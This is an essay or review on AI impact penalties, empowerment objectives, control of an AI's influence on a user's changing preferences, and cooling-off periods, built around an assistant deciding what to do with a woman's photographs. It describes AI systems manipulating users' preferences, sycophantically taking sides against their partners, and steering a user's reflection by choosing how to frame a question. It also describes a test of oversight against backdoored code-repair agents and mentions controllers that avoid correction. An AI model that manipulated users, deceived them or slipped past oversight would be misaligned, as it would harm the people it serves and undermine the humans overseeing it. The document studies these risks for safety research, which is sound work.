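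The timing matters because AUP discourages an agent from starting any plan that ends in a large impact. In the toy kitchen, an agent that penalised the whole plan might never start Alice's cake, since finishing it would rule out toast. Under the newer rule, the agent can make the dough, which both foods need, then stop and ask Alice which she wants before taking the step that would rule one out.

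The assistant could check dates for the woman's public statement, find the messages she wants to mention and write the text, then stop before posting.

The assistant can use the same rule to compare deleting the pictures with archiving them. Suppose deletion scores 10 for what she wants now and archiving scores 8. The assistant thinks there is a 0.4 chance that she would want the pictures on reflection. If she would, deleting them would be a loss of 10, so deletion has an expected loss of 4. Archiving has an expected loss of 0.5, because restoring the files takes some effort and the archive might fail. Doing nothing scores 0 and has an expected loss of 0.

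| λ | Delete: 10 − 4λ | Archive: 8 − 0.5λ | Do nothing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 0 | Delete |
| 0.5 | 8 | 7.75 | 0 | Delete |
| 1 | 6 | 7.5 | 0 | Archive |
| 20 | −70 | −2 | 0 | Do nothing |

Deletion and archiving score equally when 2 = 3.5λ, so λ, the weight, is about 0.57. The assistant archives at any weight from there up to 16, and above 16 it refuses to act. Because this range is wide, the designer doesn't need a precise weight.

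The range depends on how likely the assistant thinks she is to want the pictures back. If it puts the chance at 0.1 instead of 0.4, the two losses fall to 1 and 0.125, and the choice flips at a weight of about 2.3, so a weight of 1 would lead to deletion. As with the house sale, the assistant is more willing to take the permanent step when it is confident. The designer could set a minimum probability of regret to use whenever the loss would be permanent.

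The changes to AUP cause two more problems. First, because the rule counts only losses, it lacks the protection that made AUP pass the off-switch test, so a controller that uses it needs another safeguard against avoiding correction. Second, Q(s, a) includes the value of finishing the task, even though the penalty may stop the agent halfway. Stopping halfway does no harm with dough, but an assistant helping someone move house might give notice on the old flat and then stop before signing for the new one. It should check that the person could accept being left at any point where it might stop.

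### Setting the weight

The original method gave designers little help in choosing the weight λ. In the 2019 grid worlds, an agent with λ above 1 never reached its goal, and in SafeLife a high enough weight made the agent stop moving. Turner and colleagues suggested that a designer could start with a cautious agent and lower the weight until the agent does something useful.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the weight while the system is running. Several overseers, which can be weaker AI models, score each proposed action and a cautious fallback. The penalty is the total difference between the two sets of scores, so the overseers can flag an action as unusual without agreeing on what the agent should do. After each decision, the system observes the harm ℓ, from 0 to 1, and updates the weight:

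new λ = old λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here α is the average rate of harm the designer will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustments. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a harmful outcome raises the weight by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so nineteen harmless outcomes cancel one harmful one.

One test of this method used 300 software repairs. In about half the cases, the agent that produced the strongest candidate repair had secret instructions to include a security flaw. Without oversight, the system accepted flawed repairs in 55% of cases and solved 29% of the problems. With a target of 5%, it accepted flawed repairs in 5.0% of cases but solved only 14.3% of the problems, slightly more than the 12% it would have solved by always using the fallback. Performance fell less in a text adventure game, where a target of 10% gave 10.9% ethical violations and an average reward of 49, compared with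 21.5% and 54 without oversight.

Overman and Bayati prove that the average harm approaches the target even if an adversary chooses the situations, provided that the fallback is harmless and a high enough weight always leads to it. After n decisions, the average is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/n

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is a weight high enough to guarantee the fallback. If λ₀ = 0, λ̄ = 3 and η = 0.3, the extra term is 11/n. It allows up to 11 percentage points above the target after 100 decisions and about 1 point after 1,000.

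But people often take time to regret a decision. If the system learns about harm up to D decisions later, the guaranteed bound after n decisions rises by D/n. Suppose an assistant handles ten requests like the woman's each day across all its users, and some people take ninety days to regret a deletion. D is then 900, and even after 10,000 decisions the bound is about 9 percentage points above the target. An assistant that serves one household would never make enough such decisions for the guarantee to be of much use.

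Permanent losses pose a more basic difficulty because the update rule keeps lowering the weight until something goes wrong. Suppose the assistant faces the earlier choice between deletion and archiving for one person after another, starting at λ = 0.6. It archives twice, the weight falls to 0.57, and it deletes the third time. If that person regrets the deletion, the assistant archives for the next nineteen people and then deletes again. This may be a sensible way to limit small, frequent harms, but it is a poor way to protect someone's only photographs. Overman and Bayati note that their method is less suitable for very rare catastrophes. A designer could keep the adjustable weight for choosing among reversible actions and, for permanent losses, set a minimum weight that harmless outcomes can't reduce.

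### From the AI's options to the person's

AUP and related methods mostly measure what the agent can still do. An archive that only the assistant can open would therefore carry a small penalty, even though the woman would have lost control of her photographs.

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, had an AI increase the person's options directly. They used a measure called empowerment, which is roughly the logarithm of the number of distinguishable future states a person can reach through their own actions. More exactly, it is

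max I(A; S)

where A is a sequence of the person's actions, S is the state it leads to, and I is the mutual information between them, meaning how much one reveals about the other. The maximum is over all the ways the person might choose their actions.

In one example, a robot controls four doors. A person can't fit through door A, and doors C and D lead to the same place. Opening B and C gives the person a choice between two destinations, or one bit of empowerment. Opening all four adds no further destinations. The robot doesn't need to know where the person wants to go, whereas a robot that guessed might open only B when the person wanted C.

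Du and colleagues compared the two approaches in a grid world where blocks surrounded a simulated person. When the robot knew that the person had one of two goals, guessing the goal worked every time and took 2.6 steps on average. When the true goal was missing from the robot's list, the person reached it in only 55% of trials, sometimes because the robot had put a block on top of it. An empowering robot succeeded every time but took 4.8 steps.

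They then asked twenty people to land a simulated spacecraft with the help of an AI copilot that couldn't see the landing site. Each person played fifty rounds with an ordinary copilot and fifty with one that also tried to increase their control. As a rough substitute for empowerment, the second copilot used how widely the craft's final position varied after random actions. It mostly kept the craft steady so that the player could steer it, and the average success rate rose from 17% to 33%. People also rated their own control higher, at 4.7 out of 7 compared with 3.6, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of questions.

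When Du and colleagues gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. This kept the craft controllable, but the goal of the game was to land. An assistant could fail the woman in the same way if it kept every choice open and never did anything she asked.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) uses effective empowerment, a version of empowerment that is easier to calculate in large environments. It measures how much a person's actions influence later states given how they currently behave, rather than the most influence they could have. Agents trained to increase it outperformed earlier methods in harder versions of the block world, and the method also worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game.

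The paper also proves that, over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment sets a lower limit on how well people achieve their own goals on average. The proof assumes that people's goals are spread evenly over all possible states and a person with unlimited time can reach any state. If the second assumption holds wherever the person is, nothing is ever lost for good, so the theorem offers little reassurance about permanent deletion. Effective empowerment may also undervalue an archive. If the woman doesn't open it now, it has almost no influence on what happens to her, even though she may badly want it next year.

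### Measuring human power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, make people's power the AI's whole objective, as they also do in their 2026 paper. They build the objective in four stages:

1. **Goal attainment.** For every goal g that a person might have, the AI estimates V(g), the probability that the person would reach it, given their habits, knowledge and likely mistakes.
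2. **Individual power.** It calculates X = Σ V(g)^ζ and takes the logarithm, W = log₂ X, so that power is in bits. Setting ζ above 1 favours reliable options.
3. **Aggregate power.** It combines everyone's X into U = −(Σ 1/X^ξ)^η, with ξ at least 1 and η above 1. This favours an even distribution.
4. **Long-term power.** It adds up the expected values of U over time and gives later moments somewhat less weight.

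The AI then tends to choose actions that lead to more long-term power, but with some randomness. Heitzig and Potham hope this "soft" maximisation will reduce the danger of optimising an imperfect measure too strongly.

Suppose ζ is 2. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has X = 1² + 1² = 2, which is one bit of power. If they can choose only between two coin tosses, with four different possible results in total, X = 4 × (½)² = 1, which is zero bits. By this measure, one archive that certainly works gives the woman more power than several that might work.

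The AI also has an incentive to make promises. When it predicts what people will do, it assumes they prepare for the worst action it hasn't ruled out. If the assistant promises to restore the album whenever she asks, she can make plans that depend on getting the album back, and her measured power rises.

### When more options are not better

A couple who want a child expect to have less money, less free time and fewer places they can live. An assistant that only tried to maximise their options would have a reason to discourage them. Du and colleagues accept that general empowerment isn't the best approach when an AI can infer a person's goal accurately, and they suggest combining empowerment with goal inference. The proposal to postpone conflicts does something similar, because it starts from what the person wants.

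Options also aren't interchangeable. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a person's or agent's empowerment can stay the same if one reachable state replaces another. An assistant could delete the photographs, give the woman a subscription to a film library and leave her total options unchanged or higher. A penalty for each lost option, unlike one for a drop in the total, would apply here.

Any count also depends on how finely the designer divides up the goals. Suppose the woman can certainly achieve eight goals, one of which is to look at the photographs. X is then 8, whatever the value of ζ, and deleting the photographs lowers it to 7, a loss of about 0.2 bits. If the designer instead counts the pictures from each of eight summers as a separate goal, deleting the same photographs lowers X from 15 to 7, a loss of 1.1 bits.

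Heitzig and Potham propose to address part of this problem by defining goals as broad, possibly desirable events, drawn from the general knowledge in language models, instead of guessing each individual's goals. In their view, people's preferences change and can't be reliably identified from behaviour, so a model of one person's goals could easily be wrong. They also reject counting every exact state of the world as a goal, because the result would behave badly whenever the AI's description of the world became more detailed. However, a broad list drawn from general knowledge may still leave out something that one particular woman would miss.

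### When one person's options cost another's

The photographs are in a shared album, so deleting them would also take them from her relatives. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) argues that an agent should consider other people's prospects as well as its own future abilities. In one of the paper's examples, an agent takes a tool from a shed and carries it all day, which keeps its own options open but prevents anyone else from using the tool.

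Their basic method adds other people's expected future reward to the agent's own, with "caring coefficients" that set how much each person counts. In small grid worlds, changing these coefficients produced agents that ranged from self-centred to selfless. Another version looks only at the person who would be worst off. The following scores are made up, but they show how much the choice of method matters:

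| Option | Woman | Relatives | Equal weights | Woman counts three times | Worst off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete from the shared album | 10 | 1 | 11 | 31 | 1 |
| Archive the shared album | 8 | 4 | 12 | 28 | 4 |
| Remove from her phone only | 7 | 9 | 16 | 30 | 7 |

Equal weights and the worst-off rule both favour leaving the album alone. If the woman counts three times as much, perhaps because the assistant works for her, deletion scores one point higher.

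Heitzig and Potham's formula contains a similar choice. Suppose the woman and her brother each have X = 2. With ξ = 1, the sum of 1/X is 1, and the AI prefers a smaller sum. Giving her sole control of the album might raise her X to 4 and lower his to 1. Their combined power would still be two bits, but the sum would rise to 1.25, so the AI would reject the change. If his X fell only to 1.5, the sum would be 0.92 and the AI would accept it. With ξ = 2, however, the sum of 1/X² would rise from 0.500 to 0.507, and the AI would reject the same change. A small change in the exponent ξ can therefore decide whether her gain justifies his loss, and most people affected would never know that anyone had chosen it.

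Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also describe a version that penalises making others worse off than they were at the start but gives no credit for making them better off. This suits the relatives, who haven't asked the assistant for anything. The assistant can actively help the woman while protecting her relatives' existing access to the album. It would hide the pictures from her own view tonight. If she also wants them out of the shared album, it can tell her that her relatives will lose them too, and offer to save a full copy that they can open without her help.

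## Checking that the action does not change the person's later judgement

The woman can have a working copy of every photograph and still never restore one, because three months with the assistant have changed how she thinks of her brother. If she says on day ninety that she wants the pictures gone, her answer reflects the assistant's influence as well as her own thinking.

An action can therefore leave every external option open and still settle the conflict by changing the person who would choose among them. Testing the archive will show that it works, but not whether the person has changed.

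### Five changes that look alike from outside

Several different changes could explain why she leaves the pictures where they are.

She may be leaving the family chat muted out of habit. She has stopped thinking about it since the assistant muted it. She has nothing against going back, and one reminder might be enough.

She may have become dependent on the assistant. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) counts it as a sign of dependence when someone takes most problems to an AI and becomes distressed when it is unavailable. If she can't decide about the pictures without asking the assistant, its answer determines her decision.

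She may have lost a skill. If the assistant has written all her difficult messages, she may want to make peace but no longer know how to begin. Sharma and colleagues argue that losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to see their situation accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those values. Someone with GPS doesn't need to navigate by the stars to do any of these things, but people probably do need to know how to apologise.

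The person may come to believe something new, for example that her brother planned a quarrel. Her later judgement is better informed than her earlier one if this belief is true and worse if it is false, though evidence could correct a false belief.

Or her values may have changed. If family simply matters less to her than it did, there is no mistake to correct.

Archiving the pictures could itself make her surer that she was right to hide them, even if the assistant never mentions her brother again. In their review of the psychology of preferences, Kanwal and Tran report that people often come to value the option they chose more and the one they rejected less, especially if their original preference was weak or uncertain.

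### A model in which preferences can change

Designers usually train AI systems to maximise a reward function that stays the same throughout. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, instead make the person's preferences part of the situation that the AI acts on. In their model, s is the state of the outside world and θ is the person's cognitive state, which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how they evaluate events. When the AI takes an action a, both can change, with probabilities

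T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′), which can score any event, including events that happen when the person is in a different cognitive state. Tonight, the woman can therefore judge an assistant that would turn her against her brother by Christmas, and she can judge it differently once Christmas comes.

Sometimes no policy is best by the standards of every θ the person might reach. Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous, and their main example is a man called Bob. At each step, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, or it can do nothing, in which case he goes back to normal. Bob scores the two actions as follows:

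| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he normally is | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the AI maximises Bob's total reward over H steps, where Bob scores each step by the preferences he has at that step. Doing nothing gives a total of 10H. Showing him conspiracy theories at every step gives a reward of −100 at the first step and 100 at each later one, for a total of 100(H − 2).

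| Number of steps | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

With three or more steps, the AI does best by converting him, although he would object strongly beforehand.

Everything in this example is reversible, since the outside world stays the same and Bob recovers one step after the AI stops. But the converted Bob gives stopping a score of −100, so he will say no if the AI asks whether he wants to go back. An AI could therefore keep its promise to let him change course without ever having to act on it.

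A defender of moment-to-moment reward might reply that −100 is not low enough. If Bob dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, his score should reflect all the years he would spend as one. Carroll and colleagues answer that the converted Bob could then raise his own scores to protect his way of life, the original Bob could respond, and the two would never reach a stable result. Adding up their scores also assumes that a point means the same to both, an assumption philosophers dispute.

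### Why the original preferences don't settle it

Judging everything by the preferences the person started with protects Bob if he starts out normal, because the AI gains nothing by changing them. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, the AI will keep him one, and if he recovers, it will convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They also describe a therapy chatbot that learns a man's preferences while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and then encourages those patterns after he might have begun to question them.

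Following a person's original preferences can even lead an AI to change that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, but an AI assistant could motivate him. If he becomes a poet, he will hate it. An AI that follows his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he loses 10 points per step by the standards he then has. His preferences change as a side effect of becoming a poet, not because the AI aims to change them.

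Limiting how far ahead the AI plans doesn't solve the problem either. An AI that plans only one or two steps ahead has no incentive to convert Bob. But a recommender system that plans one step ahead will serve clickbait, because people click on it now and lose trust in the system only later. A longer horizon lets the system account for that loss but also makes slow persuasion worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues prove a version of this for simple worlds where the person can have only two sets of preferences and can't change back. If the AI can earn a higher average reward after the change than before it, then with a long enough horizon, maximising moment-to-moment reward always gives it an incentive to cause the change.

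### Eight ways to choose whose preferences count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for an AI whose user can change:

| Objective | Preferences that count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each moment | The AI gains by making the person easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | Any influence is acceptable if the person ends up approving |
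| Initial reward | Those the person had at the start | Locks them in, or makes the later person miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the AI | Can't help people improve on their natural course, and still pushes the poet into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those the person has at each moment, but the AI must leave their development as it would have been without it | May allow little except doing nothing |
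| Myopic reward | Those the person has now, looking one step ahead | Allows clickbait and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose the set, and pursuing it can still change the person |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Often allows only doing nothing |

Several of these resemble existing practice. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time roughly follow real-time reward. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its finished answers is closer to final reward, which may help explain why chatbots flatter their users. Carroll and colleagues classify Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition as a privileged reward.

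They find that every objective either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful. Their own proposal, ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability"), shows how strict the cautious ones are. It accepts a policy only if every version of the person considers it at least as good as having no AI at all, and then picks one that no other acceptable policy improves on. The woman's archive could fail this requirement. She is glad of it tonight, but if her calmer self would mind even the few clicks it takes to restore the pictures, that version of her is slightly worse off than if the assistant had done nothing.

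Constrained real-time reward comes closest to the proposal to postpone conflicts. It tells the AI to serve what the person wants at each moment, on the condition that

P(θ₀, θ₁, … | AI's policy) = P(θ₀, θ₁, … | doing nothing)

The AI must not change how likely the person's preferences are to develop in any given way. This rules out converting Bob, and it fits the requirement that the woman's verdict be her own.

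But the condition is too strict for the proposal, which needs her to reflect. If the assistant tells her that the pictures include their mother's last birthday and she changes her mind, it has broken the condition by giving her a relevant fact. The objective also doesn't require keeping the files unless her later unhappiness without them would outweigh her relief tonight. And someone has to define "doing nothing" for an assistant she already uses every day, which Carroll and colleagues admit is difficult in practice.

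### Limiting influence instead of forbidding it

Kanwal and Tran build on this model but allow the AI to influence people within limits. They require reflective endorsement, meaning that the person should not be too dissatisfied with events when judging them at the end. This is not enough here, because the converted Bob is delighted with how things turned out. The requirement works only if something else prevents the AI from turning the person into someone who will approve.

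For that they add a limit on influence. They compare the person's expected preferences under the AI's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t])

where d measures the distance between the two. The total of Δ over time must stay within a budget, and no single Δ may reach a set maximum. Suppose the woman's wish for contact with her brother, on a scale from 0 to 100, would be expected to recover to 60 after three months without the assistant but only to 35 with it. Δ is then 25, and the designer has to have decided beforehand whether that is too much.

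The baseline does not have to be inaction. Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor as the baseline for a tutoring system. For the woman, a designer might choose a tactful friend who helps her hide the pictures and is available if she wants to talk.

The formula compares averages, so it can miss large effects. If an assistant were equally likely to make her forgive her brother completely or cut him off for good, the two effects could cancel out and Δ could be zero. To catch this, a designer would need to compare the whole range of likely outcomes, as Carroll and colleagues do.

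Two more of their requirements relate to the five changes described earlier. The AI must not increase, on average, the factual errors that influence a person's preferences. This covers a false belief that the brother planned the quarrel, but deliberately excludes moral disagreements. The AI must also avoid causing too much conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values.

Kanwal and Tran distinguish what the AI does from how it presents the choice. An assistant could message a user about the same archived photos as "Photos you chose to remove" or "Photos of you and your brother". She can restore the same photos in either case, but the wording may well affect her decision. Designers who check only the AI's actions will miss this effect.

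Their requirement that an unsure AI should preserve people's options comes closest to addressing the central difficulty, because it covers people's ability to revise their beliefs and values as well as their options in the outside world. However, they describe this requirement only in words, without a formula.

They also acknowledge several open research questions: how to represent the layers of preference, how to measure dissatisfaction or distance, how large the limits should be and which baseline to use. Another difficulty is that nobody can observe θ directly, so the AI has to infer the woman's preferences from conversations that may be changing them.

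### Evidence from real conversations

Sharma and colleagues, who work at Anthropic and two other research groups, looked for this kind of influence in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They had AI models classify the conversations to avoid reading private messages. On a test set, over 95% of the main model's severity ratings were within one level of a human's rating.

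The study looked for conversations with an AI that could give someone false beliefs, replace their moral judgement with the AI's, or lead them to hand over decisions and actions that should express their own values. It mostly measured the potential for these harms, because a single conversation rarely shows what someone values or does afterwards.

Severe cases were uncommon. The most common kind, severe potential for false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

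About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms, compared with under 1% of conversations about software development. Relationships and lifestyle, which includes family quarrels, had the highest measured rate.

Some of the patterns they describe resemble what could go wrong during the woman's ninety days. People asked Claude whether they were in the wrong, and Claude judged their partners after hearing only one side, calling them "toxic" or "narcissistic" and telling users to block them. People rarely pushed back. Others sent messages Claude had written for them and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

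The study also found signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, people appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018% they appeared to have acted against their own values. These are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets a message may never return to tell the chatbot. Most of the people who adopted false beliefs expressed no regret and went on believing them.

Users' ratings support the same conclusion. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations rated with a thumbs up or down, users rated those with moderate or severe potential for harm more positively than average. They also gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they seemed to have actually adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average where people had acted or judged against their own values, but this is partly because the classifiers used expressions of regret to identify these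 cases.

A satisfaction survey on day ninety could therefore show that the woman regrets a letter the assistant wrote, but it probably wouldn't show that the assistant has given her a false picture of her brother, because she would report that the assistant had been a great help.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a model that Anthropic uses to score answers during training would discourage such behaviour. They wrote 360 prompts designed to provoke it, generated 32 answers to each and selected the answers that the model scored highest. This barely changed the rate of disempowering answers.

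The study covers one company's product, and newer models may behave differently. It also can't show that Claude changed anyone's mind, since people who already think badly of a partner may be more likely to ask for confirmation. Experiments can separate these explanations. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng and colleagues, 2025), which Sharma and colleagues cite, reports an experiment on real conflicts between people. Talking to an AI that flattered them made participants less willing to repair the relationship. This is evidence that an assistant can push someone in the woman's position towards leaving the archive closed, though people who are less willing to repair a relationship may still do so later.

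Two 2025 randomised trials of prolonged AI use, one by Kirk and colleagues and one by Luettgau and colleagues, found no clear long-term benefit to people's well-being. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, people still readily followed the AI's personal advice, so a person's willingness to take advice is poor evidence that the advice is good for them.

### Three possible tests

A designer can't tell from people's scores alone whether an influence is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues show this with the example of Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone when an AI trainer could nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges when she is tired, but once she has energy she is glad of them and wants more. Her scores are the same as Bob's. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but any rule that uses only the scores has to treat them alike, so the designer also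 needs to look at how the change came about.

One test is whether the earlier self would accept the process. On the first evening, the assistant could ask the woman whether it may remind her of good times with her brother, tell her if he gets in touch, or argue his side. Her answers would limit what it does later without deciding her conclusion. Bob would refuse to let an AI feed him conspiracy theories, so the test protects him. But Diana, when tired, would refuse the nudges too, and the woman, while angry, might refuse to hear anything in her brother's favour. The test fails in the opposite way for the poet, who would gladly accept encouragement that makes him miserable.

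Another test is whether the person could have concluded otherwise. If the woman had discovered that her brother was ill, or that he had apologised to their father, would her conversations with the assistant have allowed this to affect her conclusion? A designer can check this by having the assistant talk to simulated users with different facts and leanings. If they all end up estranged from their families, the assistant fails the test. A predictable conclusion is not a fault in itself, though, since nearly everyone who learns that the diamond is in the other box will rightly change their mind.

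The designer can also check whether her views last when she is away from the AI. Before she decides, she could spend two weeks without the assistant and talk to a friend or a cousin instead. Kanwal and Tran describe a large-scale version, in which researchers randomly assigned people to lose access to Facebook before the 2018 US election. They followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported higher well-being. If her hostility fades during the two weeks, the assistant was probably sustaining it.

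If the influence doesn't fade, that proves less. A false belief can last for years without any help from the assistant. Useful influence can also fade, as when Diana stops exercising because nobody nudges her. The test is best at detecting habit and dependence, and worst at distinguishing a lasting deception from a lasting insight. Somebody has to check the facts to detect false beliefs, so the assistant should keep a record of what it told her about her brother, which she or someone she trusts can compare with what happened.

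### When the controller can steer reflection

A capable controller could pass all three tests and still decide the outcome. Suppose it can open the final conversation about the photographs in ten honest ways. One starts with the birthday pictures, another with the quarrel, another with a question about what she wants for her nephews. The controller predicts that she would restore the pictures after seven of the openings and delete them after the other three. Picking an opening at random would give a 70% chance that she restores them, but the controller can make either result almost certain by choosing the opening deliberately.

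She would have accepted any of the ten beforehand, and she might have decided differently with different facts. Her decision may last, since people tend to grow more attached to what they have chosen. But it is evidence of which opening the controller picked, and very little evidence of what she would want on reflection.

The controller can change a person's later judgement without bad intentions. If its designers reward it when people are satisfied at the end of the window, they have given it the final-reward objective, and it can do well by guiding people towards whichever answer will satisfy them most. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman who asks an assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits, so it soothes her worries, and she ends up truly satisfied.

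A designer can make steering harder by ensuring that nothing in the controller's training depends on which answer the woman gives or how pleased she is with it. The designer can also fix the wording of the final question in advance, randomise the order of the reasons on each side, and have a different system or a person conduct the conversation. These measures protect the final conversation much better than the ninety days before it, when the controller decided which messages to show her and when to mention her family.

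### The reply that all help influences people

Kanwal and Tran would say this sets an impossible standard. They think influence on preferences is "neither bad nor avoidable", and that trying to prevent AI systems from having any is implausible. Teachers, doctors and friends change what people want, often on purpose, and people are usually grateful. An assistant that never mentions her brother also influences her, because its silence makes it easier for her to forget him. Carroll and colleagues also point out that people help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences should count.

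The reply is right that some influence is unavoidable, so we can't require the assistant to be perfectly neutral. This is also a good reason to reject rules that would stop it from telling her about the birthday pictures. But the reply gives no way to tell which influence is acceptable. The assistant can avoid calling her brother a narcissist, so the fact that some influence is unavoidable doesn't excuse the insult.

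The comparison with friends also leaves out the controller's power. A friend who wants her to cut off her brother can't predict her response to ten different openings, or affect how much she hears from everyone else. Kanwal and Tran partly accept this, since they argue that requirements on a system should become stricter as its influence grows.

If she asks the assistant during the ninety days whether she was right to cut him off, it can lay out what she has said on both sides and tell her what it doesn't know because it has heard only her account. It can also suggest that she ask someone who was there.

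## Making sure the postponed question gets answered

Even if the assistant has kept the photographs safe and has not turned the woman against her brother, the ninety days can run out before anyone asks her what she wants. The service then deletes the files, which satisfies her present want although nobody chose it over her reflective preference.

### How a postponement becomes permanent

A temporary arrangement can become the normal one, which makes it harder to reverse. On the morning after the quarrel, she could put the pictures back and hardly anyone would notice. By May, she can still do it in two clicks, but her relatives are used to the album without them, and restoring them would look like an announcement that she has forgiven him.

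She may also forget, because the quarrel fades and an archive she never opens doesn't remind her of it. Meanwhile, she may become unable to undo the action because she changes her phone, loses a password or misses an email about new storage rules.

Adaptation is harder to judge than forgetting. Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, quote Adam Smith's observation that people sooner or later adapt to whatever becomes their permanent situation. If she is content without the pictures in May, her contentment alone doesn't show whether she has changed her mind about them or adapted to a loss she believes is final.

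Inertia can also favour keeping the files. If the archive never expires, they stay there for good, and a woman who truly wanted them destroyed never gets what she asked for. In both cases the outcome depends on the archive's settings, which the assistant may have chosen in a few seconds.

### Do people use a right to change their minds?

American law gives buyers three days to cancel many contracts, including most door-to-door sales. Lawmakers hoped that a few days of thought would free buyers from a pushy salesman's influence. These cooling-off rights resemble the archive, since the person gets what they agreed to and has a known period in which to undo it.

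Few buyers use a right to cancel. *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014) reports a 2010 survey of businesses subject to cooling-off rules, mostly home improvement contractors and some gyms. Sovern's assistants called 1,875 businesses, and 200 agreed to answer. Of the 155 that gave customers written notice of the right to cancel, 35% said that buyers never cancelled within three days, and another 29% said that fewer than 1% did. Only 3% reported a cancellation rate of 10% or more.

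Sovern also describes two surveys for the Federal Trade Commission in 1981 that had similar results. In one, none of the buyers reported using the right, although about 80% said the seller had told them about it before they agreed to buy. In the other, company executives estimated that customers cancelled 0.3% of contracts within three days.

These low cancellation rates have several possible explanations, and the rates don't show which is correct. Most buyers may have been happy, since 78% of those in the first 1981 survey called themselves very satisfied. In Marketplace's *Cooling off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024), Sovern says that businesses may be offering better deals because customers can back out, or that the right to cancel may do no good.

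Timing may be another explanation. About 82% of the buyers in the 1981 survey received their goods only after the three days were over, so they had to decide whether to cancel before they could use what they had bought. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Consumers rarely use the right to cancel a contract* (2014) reports Sovern's view that people often realise too late that they want to cancel. Of the few dissatisfied buyers in the survey, 27% did nothing because they didn't want to offend the salesperson, and 19% because it was too much trouble.

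How the seller tells people about the right to cancel seems to matter. Among businesses that gave only a written notice, 53% said that buyers never cancelled, compared with 27% of those that also mentioned the right aloud. The businesses chose whether to mention it, so those that did may have differed in other ways, and the figures rely on sellers' memories. Still, the result fits research from Deakin University in Australia. Harrison reports in *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* that customers offered a cooling-off period didn't change their minds even when they thought the alternative was better, and that around 30% responded only when the seller contacted them to ask whether they still wanted to opt in.

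That last finding is about defaults, meaning what happens if a person does nothing. A buyer who does nothing keeps the purchase under a cooling-off right, but not when the seller must ask again and get a yes. An archive that deletes its contents on day ninety works like the cooling-off right, so the pictures would be destroyed if the woman did nothing.

### What a compulsory wait can show

A waiting period delays the action itself. Some American states make people wait several days between buying a handgun and receiving it, and the delay is automatic. *Handgun waiting periods reduce gun deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) used data from 1970 to 2014 to compare changes in gun deaths between states that introduced such laws and states without them. It estimated that the laws reduced gun homicides by about 17%.

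States that pass gun laws may differ from others in ways that also affect violence, so the researchers looked separately at a 1994 federal law that imposed a temporary waiting period on states that hadn't chosen one. *Waiting periods reduce deaths from guns, study suggests* (2017) reports that gun homicides fell 17% and gun suicides fell about 6%. MinnPost's *Study finds that waiting periods for gun purchases save lives* (2017) reports that homicides without guns didn't change significantly, which suggests that would-be killers did not switch to other weapons.

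Later estimates are weaker. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* (2024) estimates that total gun deaths are about 5% lower from the fifth year after a state introduces a waiting period, with a 95% interval from 12% lower to 4% higher. For homicides alone, it estimates a fall of only 1%, with an even wider interval. Waiting periods probably save some lives, but the 17% figure is very uncertain.

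Even the larger figure wouldn't show that people had reflected. Nobody asks buyers to think again or gives them new information. A man who never collects his gun may have reconsidered, or he may just have sobered up. *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults* points out that the delay also gives the police time to find out whether someone is buying for a person who isn't allowed a gun. The wait could then prevent a killing without changing anyone's mind.

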